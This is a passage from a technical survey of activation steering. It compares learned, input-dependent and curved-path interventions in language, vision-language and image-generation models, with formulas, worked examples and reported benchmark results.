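The curved path helped most for the quarter of persona pairs with the highest ratios. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers at intermediate points were more consistent with each other (0.72, against 0.58 for the straight path), and personality scores moved towards the target on 69% of steps, compared with 52%. Gains were similar in the other two models. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratios, the two paths did about equally well. Three people rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues from 1 to 5, and gave the curved path 3.82 and the straight path 3.41.

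About 60% of random pairs had a ratio above 1.2, but that threshold may not suit other ways of measuring distance. Xu and colleagues count movement as longer in directions where personas rarely vary, so their ratio reflects this weighting as well as the shape of the manifold. The weighting also contributed to the steering results. Without it, consistency in Llama was 0.65, halfway between the scores for the straight line and the full method.

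Other evidence suggests that straight lines suit much of activation space. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits each activation into the part that lies along the directions in which nearby natural activations vary, and the remainder. A feature with a fixed direction of its own falls in the first part, because changing its strength moves the activation along that direction. A feature on a circle around the origin falls in the remainder, because moving around a circle is at right angles to the line from its centre.

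In a small network trained on two tasks, keeping only the first part preserved performance on the task that used straight features but reduced accuracy on the other, arithmetic on a circle, to chance. Keeping only the second part did the opposite. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues found most of the interpretable content in the first part, except in tasks with known curved geometry. They measured this content by converting activations into words, so the result does not directly show how well either kind of steering would work.

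The clearest evidence for manifold steering comes from such exceptions. Days, months, letters and ages have a known order, and the model's next token names the value directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and whole written answers. Nobody knows in advance what should lie halfway between refusing and complying, or whether those states form one curve. In their language experiments, they also edited only one late layer, which left few layers after it that could react to an unnatural activation.

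Fitting a curve also takes more data than computing a difference in means, which often needs only a few hundred pairs. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behaviour, and Xu and colleagues needed about 80,000 answers from each model to map its personas.

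## Interventions that are learned or depend on the input

Additive steering uses one direction and one strength for every token. Other methods let the activation determine whether to steer, how strongly, or in which direction, and most of them learn this dependence from examples. They usually need more data or computation than computing a difference in means, and some have no single number that a user can adjust to make steering stronger or weaker.

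### Switching steering on and off

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed, multiplies the added vector by a gate g:

h ← h + g·αs

The gate is 1 if the input matches a condition and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a developer could add a refusal vector only when a request looks harmful. The strength α keeps its usual meaning when the gate is 1, but no value of α has any effect if the gate is wrongly 0.

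A later method, DSAS, replaces the on-off gate with the output of a logistic probe, so g can take any value between 0 and 1. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* tested it on eleven tasks and found little benefit over ungated addition. Average success in Qwen2.5 7B was 67.7% with DSAS and 65.1% with ungated addition. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was 49.0% with DSAS and 51.3% with ungated addition. These tests measured success on prompts that called for steering, so they did not measure how well the gate avoids steering on other prompts.

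*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) uses one stage to determine whether to steer and another to build a vector for the particular input.

A gate can also control how many layers to steer. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, trained a small network to rank the 32 layers of two 8-billion-parameter models for each prompt. The prompts were yes-or-no questions about personality traits. A classifier predicted which answer matched the trait, and the gate added layers, up to five, as long as they made that answer more likely.

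With three layers per prompt, the ranking achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama and 66% in Aya, a multilingual model. A simpler rule steered one fixed set of three layers when the classifier predicted "yes" and another when it predicted "no". It matched or beat the ranking in 19 of 24 comparisons that used the gate. Much of the benefit of adapting to the input therefore came from predicting the right answer, which may not help in tasks without two fixed answers. Finding the two fixed sets took 155 times as many model runs as preparing the ranker's training data. With equal computation, the simpler rule beat the ranking in every comparison in Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 in Llama.

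### Learning a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used prompting as a guide for designing a better intervention. They generated a response with a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy, and then ran the model on the same response without that request. The difference between the two runs' activations at a token is the effect of the request at that token. This effect was large for some tokens and close to zero for others. Adding a fixed vector at every token does not reproduce this pattern, and neither does setting every token's component along the vector to the same value.

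Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes a strength for each token:

h ← h + α·λ(h)·z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training sets the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while the user still controls the overall strength α. Suppose z = (1, 0), w = (0, 1), b = −3 and α = 1. Then the activation (3, 4) has λ = 1 and becomes (4, 4), (6, 8) has λ = 5 and becomes (11, 8), and (3, 2) does not change.

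Heyman and Vandeputte sampled 1,000 responses per trait and removed those that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so that PSR would copy prompting only where it had worked. They trained PSR to minimise the squared difference between the activations it produced and those produced by prompting, at the steered layer and all later layers. They also tried training it to make the prompted response more probable.

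The table shows how strongly the steered answers displayed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until every method had a coherence score of 80. All the trained versions in the table used the squared-difference objective.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
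| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| PSR, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

In the two Llama models, most of the single-layer gain came from training the vector. Varying the strength by token added about 10 to 12 points in all three models when PSR steered one layer, but made almost no difference when it steered every layer. Later layers may partly correct the effect of steering every token with the same strength. At the steered layer, a fixed vector left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but the gap narrowed in later layers.

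PSR applied at all layers closely reproduced the prompt's effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, from layer 10 onwards, it produced activations closer to those under the original sycophancy prompt than other prompts asking for the same trait did.

Copying the prompt's effect worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing a particular number of sections. Training for the probability of the response usually worked better than training to match activations, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot capture everything such a prompt does. With this objective and α = 1, single-layer PSR followed 55–66% of the instructions across four models, compared with 11–19% for a trained fixed vector. But PSR learns a single behaviour, so it cannot take the number in "three sections" as an input.

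### Keeping the direction and learning only the strength

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS) changes less of the original recipe. It takes a direction d from an ordinary probe and learns only how far to move along it:

h ← h + (w·h + b)d

Unlike PSR, CLAS allows negative strengths. With the numbers from the PSR example, the activation (3, 2) has a strength of −1 and moves to (2, 2). The formula has no separate α, because training sets the size of the edit. A user could multiply the learned strength by a constant, but the edit is not trained for rescaled strengths.

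For most tasks, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* used 200 labelled prompts to find the direction at each layer and ten example responses to learn w and b. It trained w and b using the probability of each next token in those responses. Average success on the eleven tasks rose from 65.1% with a fixed strength to 86.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 74.4% to 88.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. Learning the strengths in the Qwen model took 168 seconds, compared with 3,623 seconds for finding a fixed strength by generating and grading responses.

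The benefit depended on the task. Averaged over four models, success at eliciting step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems rose from 42% to 76%. Success rose by only 1.5 points for positive sentiment and fell by almost 5 points for ornate vocabulary. A fixed strength seems to be enough when the whole response should change in the same way.

Because the sign can change within a response, CLAS could make one field of a structured answer positive and another negative, using a single direction at each layer. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) extends the method by training the strengths for several behaviours together. On one combination of behaviours, the average score was 45.5 with fixed addition, 73.4 with separately trained strengths, 95.5 with jointly trained strengths and 95.4 with prompting.

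### Training the direction as well

LoReFT, a method by Wu and colleagues, learns a small subspace and the values that an activation should take inside it:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, Wh + b gives the new ones, and Rᵀ maps the change back into the full space. The part of the activation perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. If R has one row, the edit sets one component to a target, as in the earlier formula h + (t − s·h)s, but the target now depends on the activation. For example, if R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = −3, the activation (3, 4) has a target of 1 and becomes (1, 4), while (6, 8) has a target of 5 and becomes (5, 8).

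LoReFT learns R, W and b from example responses by next-token prediction. Since the new coordinates replace the old ones, the formula has no strength setting.

ReFT-r1 learns a single direction, z, meant to both detect a concept and produce it. Heyman and Vandeputte explain that during training it steers only activations that already express the concept, but in use it adds αz at every token. In use it is therefore ordinary additive steering with a trained vector, and the strength α can still be adjusted.

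The standard test for these methods is AxBench, whose concepts include instructions such as using C++ syntax. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the question and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.630 with Gemma 2 9B. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a fixed vector without ReFT-r1's detection mechanism and got almost the same scores (0.504 and 0.633), so the mechanism does not seem to improve steering.

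RePS changes the training signal. It uses preference optimisation, which compares a preferred response with a rejected one and rewards an increase in

log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)

Training doesn't reward an edit that makes the preferred and rejected responses more probable by the same factor, so it concentrates on what distinguishes them. This requires a rejected response for every preferred one. A single vector trained this way scored 0.606 on AxBench in the smaller model and 0.892 in the larger one, well above ReFT-r1. Preference training also raised LoReFT's score from 0.722 to 0.805 in the smaller model, but lowered it from 0.777 to 0.757 in the larger one.

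Taking the direction from a probe sometimes worked better than learning it. A simpler variant of LoReFT, restricted to one dimension, has the same form as CLAS, except that training also chooses the direction d. With ten example responses per task, CLAS did better in three of four models (for example, 86.3% against 76.8% in Qwen2.5 7B) but worse in Llama 3.2 1B (58.3% against 65.1%). CLAS also used labelled prompts that the LoReFT variant did not, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

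### Re-evaluating the direction after each step

PSR and CLAS vary the strength but always move along the same line at a given layer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, let the direction change as the activation moves. They learn a score that is high where activations from good examples are common and low where those from bad examples are common:

f(h) = log(p₊(h) / p₋(h)) = w·φ(h) + b

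Here p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two groups, and φ(h) contains the activation's entries and products of those entries. The gradient of f is the direction in which the score rises fastest. ODESteer takes a small step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new position, and repeats.

Additive steering is the special case in which the gradient is the same everywhere. If both groups are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, the gradient of f is μ₊ − μ₋, the difference in means. A linear probe also gives a constant gradient. When the score includes product terms, the gradient depends on the activation.

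Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and the score is f = xy, so the gradient is (y, x). At (1, 0) the gradient is (0, 1), and adding twice that gradient gives (1, 2), with a score of 2. Adding it only once gives (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 1), and adding this new gradient gives (2, 2), with a score of 4. The two-step route is slightly longer, but the extra distance does not explain its higher score, since a single addition covering the same distance from the start would reach about (1, 2.41), with a score of only 2.41.

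The total step size T replaces α as the strength setting. If an activation moves continuously uphill, its score stays positive once it becomes positive. In practice, steps have a finite size and can overshoot, and a positive score only means that the activation resembles the good examples. Zhao and colleagues report that ODESteer improves on one-step methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on a helpfulness test and 2.4% on a toxicity test. ODESteer also uses a different score from those methods, so these gains don't show how much the repeated steps contribute.

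*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) criticises such methods for reacting only to the current activation. Its method approximates the model's layers as linear maps and uses control theory to plan the edits.

*Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) argues that a direction that varies between activations could also explain why a fixed vector sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. In the example, adding (0, 1) raises the score when x is positive but lowers it when x is negative. Adding it to (−1, 1) gives (−1, 2) and lowers the score from −1 to −2. Adding the gradient at (−1, 1), which is (1, −1), gives (0, 0) and raises the score to 0. The paper's method also learns a score and follows its local gradient, and it uses a shared concept space to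 coordinate edits at several layers. The paper reports stronger and more reliable control than with fixed vectors, including in long responses.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses example activations to compute a direction that varies with the activation being steered. It compares activations using a kernel, a function that measures similarity. With one choice of kernel, each target example moves the activation towards itself and each source example moves it away, with nearby examples counting most. With a linear kernel, the method reduces to the difference in means. With other kernels, the examples must be available while the model runs, rather than only a single vector that summarizes them.

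### Producing an edit from a written description

All these methods need new examples for each new behaviour. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs parameters for another network, can avoid this by learning from many behaviours at once. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained one to read a description c of the wanted behaviour and produce a steering vector:

h ← h + H(c, x)

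The hypernetwork H is a copy of the steered model with its later layers removed. In the best version, H also takes the model's activations on the user's prompt x as input, so the same description gives different vectors for different prompts. Training adjusts H so that the steered model assigns a high probability to example responses. The training data covered about 16,000 descriptions with 72 prompts each, for a total of more than a million examples.

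On descriptions that were not in the training data, HyperSteer scored 0.608 with Gemma 2 2B, above the 0.509 of ReFT-r1 vectors trained separately for each concept but below the 0.762 of prompting. A version of HyperSteer that did not receive the user's prompt as input scored 0.373, so much of the performance came from fitting the vector to the prompt. Scores on new descriptions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions, so each further gain of the same size requires adding more descriptions than the last.

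FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Steering Vector*, combines a written description with repeated steps. It learns a velocity field v, which gives the direction and speed of movement for each activation h, time t and description c. Starting at t = 0, it repeats this update N times:

h ← h + (T/N)·v(h, t, c), then t ← t + T/N

A single transformer block reads the description and the earlier tokens and outputs the velocity. If the velocity v depended only on c, FLAS would reduce to adding a fixed vector with strength T. Training uses next-token prediction on example responses and needs no bad examples. It also penalises the network for giving different concepts similar velocities. Manifold steering tries to keep the path close to natural activations, but nothing in FLAS's training objective does this.

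Training varied T randomly between 0.5 and 2 so that it would work as a strength setting. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept rating was still rising at T = 4, but fluency had fallen to about 0.85 out of 2. T therefore still works as a strength setting, but only up to a point. Without the penalty for similar velocities, fluency at T = 4 was only about 0.2.

At T = 2 and with three steps, FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts in Gemma 2 2B, well above prompting's 0.762. In the 9B model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting 1.091. This smaller difference is weak evidence of an advantage, because the prompting scores come from earlier work with a different set of concepts. Jin and colleagues had to draw their own 100 concepts because the AxBench list had not been released. For the 2B model, sampling uncertainty alone was about ±0.05.

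FLAS worked better with several steps. In the 2B model, it scored 0.837 with one step and 1.020 with ten, hardly more than with three. Its paths also curved. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in very different directions from the late ones, with cosines below 0.25. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved movement that differs between tokens. But each extra step also runs the activation through the transformer block again, so the benefit could come from the extra computation. PSR at all layers, which uses a fixed direction at each layer, also beat prompting on AxBench in both models, though only on concepts it had trained on.

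### Data, transparency and the strength setting

The table compares what the main methods learn and what they need before they can steer a new behaviour.

| Method | What it learns | Needed for a new behaviour | Strength setting in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | when to steer | examples of the behaviour and the condition | α, while the gate is open |
| CLAS | strength for each token | labelled prompts and a few responses | none |
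| PSR | direction and strength for each token | responses to prompts that ask for the behaviour | α |
| ReFT-r1 | direction | example responses | α |
| LoReFT | subspace and target values | example responses | none |
| ODESteer | score over activations | good and bad examples | T |
| HyperSteer | how to turn a description into a vector | a description | none |
| FLAS | how to turn a description into a path | a description | T |

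HyperSteer and FLAS do most of their computation in advance, so each new behaviour requires little more. FLAS trains 98 million parameters for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for the 9B model, and HyperSteer trains more than 26 times as many. Both need retraining for every new base model. PSR needs only two vectors and one number per layer, but it must be trained again for each behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that learned interventions generally balanced efficacy and side effects better than methods without training.

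The simpler edits are also easier to inspect. A researcher can look at PSR's direction and see which tokens get a high strength, while a large network produces the edit in HyperSteer or FLAS. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* argues that CLAS has another advantage, because its directions can also detect the concept. Averaged over layers, they detected concepts with 93–97% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 68–74% for the directions learned by the LoReFT variant and 66–68% for random ones. This is partly because CLAS takes its directions from probes trained for detection.

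The same experiments show that steering can work well without a meaningful direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, CLAS with a random direction at each layer succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a fixed strength with the probe's directions and 32.0% for a fixed strength with random directions. In the three Llama models, CLAS with random directions did worse than a fixed strength with the probe's directions, but far better than a fixed strength with random ones. A learned strength can carry much of the information about what to do at each token, so success with CLAS is weak evidence that its direction represents the concept.

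## Steering vision-language, image and speech models

Models that work with images or sound also compute activations layer by layer, so the same kinds of hooks can edit those activations. In a vision-language model, a separate network, the vision encoder, cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connecting layer converts these vectors to the language model's width, and they then pass through the same layers as the text tokens. Many speech models treat short frames of sound in the same way. A researcher can therefore edit activations in the encoder, at the image or audio tokens inside the language model, at the text tokens, or at the output of a single attention head.

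### Where and when an edit can act

An edit works best where the model holds the relevant information. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) searches three vision-language models for the parts that determine their answers about the relative positions of two objects. It uses activation patching, which runs a model on two images that are identical except that the objects have swapped places, then copies one attention head's output from the first run into the second. If the copy fully restores the first run's preference between the two answers, the head has a recovery score of 1.

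No single head in the vision encoders had much effect, with scores of at most 0.05 apart from one noisy case. But copying the encoder's entire output gave scores between 0.98 and 1, so the encoder does supply the positions, and this information is spread over many heads. In the language part, a few heads in the middle and late layers had large effects, and the best head in Gemma 3 4B scored 1 on its own.

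Steering an image generator can also involve choosing when to edit. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, running the same network each time, so an edit can act at all of these steps or only some. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model called DAO to answer questions about the finished image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's activations at an intermediate step. The generator took 28 steps. Between steps 6 and 21, DAO's accuracy improved little on layout, lighting and viewpoint, but much more on textures, clothing, hair and colours. Composition therefore seems to settle earlier than fine detail, although DAO's wrong answers at early steps may also reflect a failure to read information that was already present.

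### Amplifying a difference inside an attention head

Vision-language models often confuse left with right or front with behind. Stöhr and colleagues tried to correct this in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and InternVL 3.5 4B, using drawings of coloured shapes, rendered 3D objects and photographs. They paired each image with one in which the two objects had swapped places.

They ranked the heads in the language part by recovery score, then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages until the model lost at least 90% of its preference for the answers it normally gave. This took a median of 1 of 272 heads in Gemma, 7 of 832 in Ministral and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL. Replacing heads in random order took 91, 208 and 576. The top heads are necessary for the task but can't perform it alone, since the behaviour returned only when at least 70% of all heads were working normally.

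For each selected head, Stöhr and colleagues computed its average output μ and a unit vector v from the difference in means between images with opposite answers, such as "left" and "right". Their edit, projective steering, is

h ← h + α((h − μ)·v)v

Suppose that μ = (2, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2.75, the strength used throughout the paper. The output (3, 4) then moves to (5.75, 4), and (1, 4) moves to (−1.75, 4). Each output moves further from the average, on the side where it started. The formula resembles partial ablation with a negative coefficient, except that it measures the component from the average instead of from zero. It needs no information about the right answer, but it can correct a mistake only if the head's output is already on the right side and the rest of the model outweighs that output.

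Stöhr and colleagues compared this with adding a fixed shift to the same heads, as in inference-time intervention. The table shows the average change in F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises a model for favouring one of the two answers.

| Model | Unsteered F1 | Change with a shift | Change with projective steering | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.9 | −0.4 | +7.2 | 7.6 |
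| InternVL 3.5 4B | 94.8 | −0.2 | +2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 83.8 | −0.2 | +6.3 | 6.5 |

The gaps for InternVL and Ministral understate the difference between the methods. The shift's direction separates correct from incorrect answers, so it is undefined on datasets where the model makes no mistakes, and the shift's averages leave those datasets out. On only the datasets where the shift is defined, the gap is about 8.5 points for InternVL (two of eight datasets) and 10.8 for Ministral (five of eight).

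But the two methods also use different directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of making the edit depend on the input. The shift was also only a tenth of a standard deviation, because larger shifts usually lowered accuracy. When Stöhr and colleagues chose a separate strength for each of the three most promising cases, the shift raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.1 points, but it still did worse than projective steering on most datasets.

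Projective steering did not improve Gemma's chance-level accuracy on questions about front and behind, probably because the selected head showed no clear difference between the answers and so left little to amplify. Ministral gained 24.0 points on photographs of objects in front of or behind each other but lost 2.3 points on a dataset it had answered perfectly without steering. Average accuracy on the training data rose with α up to 2.75 and then declined.

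Stöhr and colleagues also tested each model on general yes-or-no questions about images. Projective steering changed the average F1 score by +0.1 to −1.9 points, depending on the model and test, and the largest single loss was 4.4 points. The shift lowered the score by at most 0.5 points, as expected given its small effect on the intended task. ScalingVis, which changes how strongly the model attends to the image, lowered Gemma's accuracy by up to 17.2 points.

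### Choosing a vector by the kind of question

Vision-language models also hallucinate, describing things that aren't in the image. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that a single truthfulness vector is too crude because the direction differs between kinds of question. They grouped questions from two datasets into four clusters by meaning. In each cluster, they paired every image and question with a true answer and a false one, averaged the difference in the attention heads' outputs at the last token, and used PCA to reduce noise. For a new question, they use the vector of the cluster whose average embedding is closest to the question's own.

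Another vector targets visual perception. Yin and colleagues built it by contrasting a clean image, paired with a list of the objects in it, with a noisy version paired with a list of absent objects. They then added each of the two vectors, at its own strength, to the heads where its contrast was largest.

Despite its name, the method adapts only to the wording of the question. It chooses the truthfulness vector based on that wording, so the same question about two different images gets the same vector, and the perception vector never changes.

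Yin and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 7B while it wrote captions for 500 photographs. VTI, an earlier method, adds fixed vectors in both the vision encoder and the language model.

| Edit | Captions with an invented object | Invented objects as a share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% |
| Perception vector only | 42.4% | 13.2% |
| Truthfulness vector only | 34.2% | 11.7% |
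| Both vectors | 30.8% | 11.4% |
| VTI | 35.8% | 11.1% |

The truthfulness vector contributed most of the improvement. The combined method produced fewer captions with errors than VTI, but about the same share of invented objects. These measures don't penalise a caption for leaving things out, so some of the gain could come from less detailed captions.

On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, steering raised the total for four subtests from 565.3 to 660.0 in LLaVA and from 587.3 to 633.3 in Qwen-VL, out of a possible 800. The best evidence for choosing a vector by question also comes from MME. When Yin and colleagues merged the truthfulness vectors into one, scores improved less, and Qwen-VL's score for questions about position fell below its unsteered level. However, they compared two to five clusters on the same benchmark and found that four worked best, so the advantage may be smaller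 on new data.

The vectors also improved accuracy on datasets unlike those used to build them. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.3% on school science questions and from 43.4% to 56.0% on questions about named people, places and things. Qwen-VL gained 1.6 points on the science questions and 4.0 points on the named-entity questions.

Steering strength had the same effect as in text models. In Qwen-VL, the F1 score on a test of object hallucination rose at moderate strengths and fell steeply at higher ones. Steering more attention heads had a similar effect, so the number of heads acts as a second strength setting.

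### A learned module for vision-language models

*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored vector with a small trained network. The user supplies a target statement and a contrasting one, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". At each layer, the network receives the current activation, the activation the model would have had without steering, and activations for the two statements. One part of the network computes a change from these inputs, and a gate scales each entry of that change by a value between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the result by a strength λ and adds it to the current activation.

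The same network is used for every layer and has 0.14% as many parameters as the steered model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. It was trained on images paired with steered descriptions and stories generated by a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Because it takes the statements as input, it can steer towards new topics without further training, much as HyperSteer and FLAS do in text models.

On five topics absent from its training data, SteerVLM scored 0.71 out of 1 with a model as judge, compared with 0.57 for contrastive activation addition. People who rated examples from two of the topics, without knowing which method produced them, gave SteerVLM 7.1 out of 10 and contrastive activation addition 6.2. In a separate comparison, SteerVLM scored 0.78 and prompting scored 0.57. The judge in that comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had also written SteerVLM's training examples, so its scores may favour SteerVLM's style.

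SteerVLM's gain was smaller on a test of object hallucination, where it raised accuracy from 84.5% without steering to 86.4%. A vector from a single pair of prompts reached 84.7%, while contrastive activation addition lowered accuracy to 56.2%. SteerVLM also needs extra runs of the model to obtain the unsteered activations and the activations for the two statements.

### A curved path through an image generator

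Activation Transport showed that simple edits can add a style to an image or remove an object. Other visual properties pass through recognisable stages. Hair can be straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily, and a caterpillar becomes a butterfly by way of a chrysalis, which is not a mixture of the two. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can reach such stages in order.

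They chose ten concepts with five stages each, including age, facial expression, weather and the phases of the moon. For each concept, they generated images with FLUX.1 from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed only in the words for the stage. They recorded what block 18 added to the activation of each image patch. When they removed this block's contribution, the images no longer followed the words for the stage.

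Butt and colleagues found that the average activations for the intermediate stages do not lie on the line from the first of the five stages to the last, as they would if steering along a straight line were enough. They measured how far each stage departed from this line, where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it. Every intermediate stage scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7.

Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve γ through the stages. A small network e gives each activation a position z = e(h) on the curve, and the edit adds the difference between two points on it:

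h ← h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Suppose γ(z) = (z, z²). With α = 1, the edit adds (1, 1) to an activation at z = 0 but (1, 3) to one at z = 1. If the curve is a straight line, the edit adds the same vector at every z, as in ordinary additive steering. Training makes differences along the curve match the measured differences between stages, and penalises positions that put the stages in the wrong order. The curve is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which gives each of the activation's 3,072 entries its own smooth function of z, so a researcher can plot how any entry changes with the concept.

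As the steering strength increased, images steered with a fixed direction tended to stay at the first stage and then jump to a late one. Straight hair suddenly became curly, and a young face suddenly became old. With KANSteer, the hair became wavy before curly, and the face passed through middle age. The mountain-car video model showed a similar contrast, where steering along a straight line made the car jump.

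To measure the difference, Butt and colleagues generated 600 new images for each stage. The direction score in the table is the cosine similarity between the change in the image and the change in its description, both measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. FID measures how much the steered images, as a group, differ from images generated by prompting, and lower is better.

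| Test | Direction score, fixed | Direction score, KANSteer | FID, fixed | FID, KANSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| Fitted on the first three stages only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

KANSteer did better in every row, although Butt and colleagues fitted the curve only to activations from one-step generation. In the last row, both methods had to extrapolate to two stages that were not in their training data. KANSteer could still produce curly and coily hair, while the fixed direction produced visible flaws. With all five stages, KANSteer's images were also slightly closer to the unsteered ones on average, so its advantage did not come from making larger changes.

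These scores show that KANSteer can reach the intermediate stages, but not that its strength setting is smooth, because Butt and colleagues used separate images to choose the strength that best matched each stage's description. The evidence about what happens between those stages comes from example images.

Summer and autumn were exceptions to the averages. In one-step generation, the fixed direction had better direction scores for both (0.041 against 0.033 for summer and 0.155 against 0.098 for autumn) and changed the images less. KANSteer helped most with hair curliness, where its predicted changes in activation had an average cosine of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 for the fixed direction. Across all concepts, the figures were 0.55 and 0.37. Even for hair curliness, by one measure, a straight line accounts for about 75% of the curve's variation.

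Block 18's largest update to an image patch was typically 120 to 160 times as long as the median update. Such patches would have made up about 99% of the squared error, so Butt and colleagues left the longest 1% of updates out of the fit. Cancelling the updates at these patches barely changed the image.

These patches, like the long first-token activations in text models, may respond differently to a rotation than to an added vector. Vu and Nguyen, You and colleagues, and Ghasemi and colleagues all tested their rotation methods on language models, and Butt and colleagues did not include rotation in their comparison. The evidence for rotation therefore comes mostly from text, and rotation's advantages may not carry over to image patches or audio frames.

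### Comparing methods at an equal change to the image

The amount by which an image changes gives a common scale for methods with different strength settings. Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, used this to compare a learned edit with LoRA, which adds small trained updates to a model's weights. Their edit adds the following to the activation:

s · f(t) · (a ⊙ GN(h) + b)

GN(h) is the normalised activation, which the vectors a and b rescale and shift. A small network computes a and b from the prompt. The factor f(t) is small during the early denoising steps and grows towards the end, so the edit mainly affects appearance and texture. The user sets only s, and at s = 0 the generator behaves as before.

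Wu and Summa trained the edit on paintings in four styles, including Impressionism and Japanese ukiyo-e, and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured how similar each steered image was to its unsteered version and how much closer it came to reference paintings. In all four styles, every increase in s made the style stronger, though not in equal steps, and made the image less like the original. For Art Nouveau, the table compares the gain in style at nearly equal similarity to the original image.

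| Similarity to the original, learned edit | Similarity to the original, LoRA | Style gain, learned edit | Style gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

The learned edit produced 33%, 41% and 80% more style. The 80% figure is somewhat too favourable, because the learned edit had also changed the image more. When Wu and Summa raised LoRA's strength further, its style gain eventually reversed. They also extracted a single fixed direction from the learned edit's changes. At equal similarity, that direction gave only about 69% as much style as the learned edit, which suggests that adapting the edit to the prompt and the activation helped.

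Yamamoto and colleagues applied the same principle to eight attributes, including watercolour style, rain and golden-hour lighting. Their method trains a LoRA so that DAO, reading the activations at step 6, becomes more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium. This changes the model's weights rather than editing its activations directly.

Yamamoto and colleagues compared using DAO to train a LoRA with two other ways to train one. The first replaces DAO with a vision-language model that is given a preview of the image decoded at the same step. The second, Concept Sliders, uses a pair of prompts with and without the attribute. They varied the strength of each method and used DreamSim, a measure of visual difference, to compare the steered images with their unsteered versions. For each limit on the average difference, the table gives each method's highest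 share of images in which a judge model detected the attribute.

| Method | Difference up to 0.3 | Difference up to 0.4 | Difference up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview read by a vision-language model | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| DAO | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

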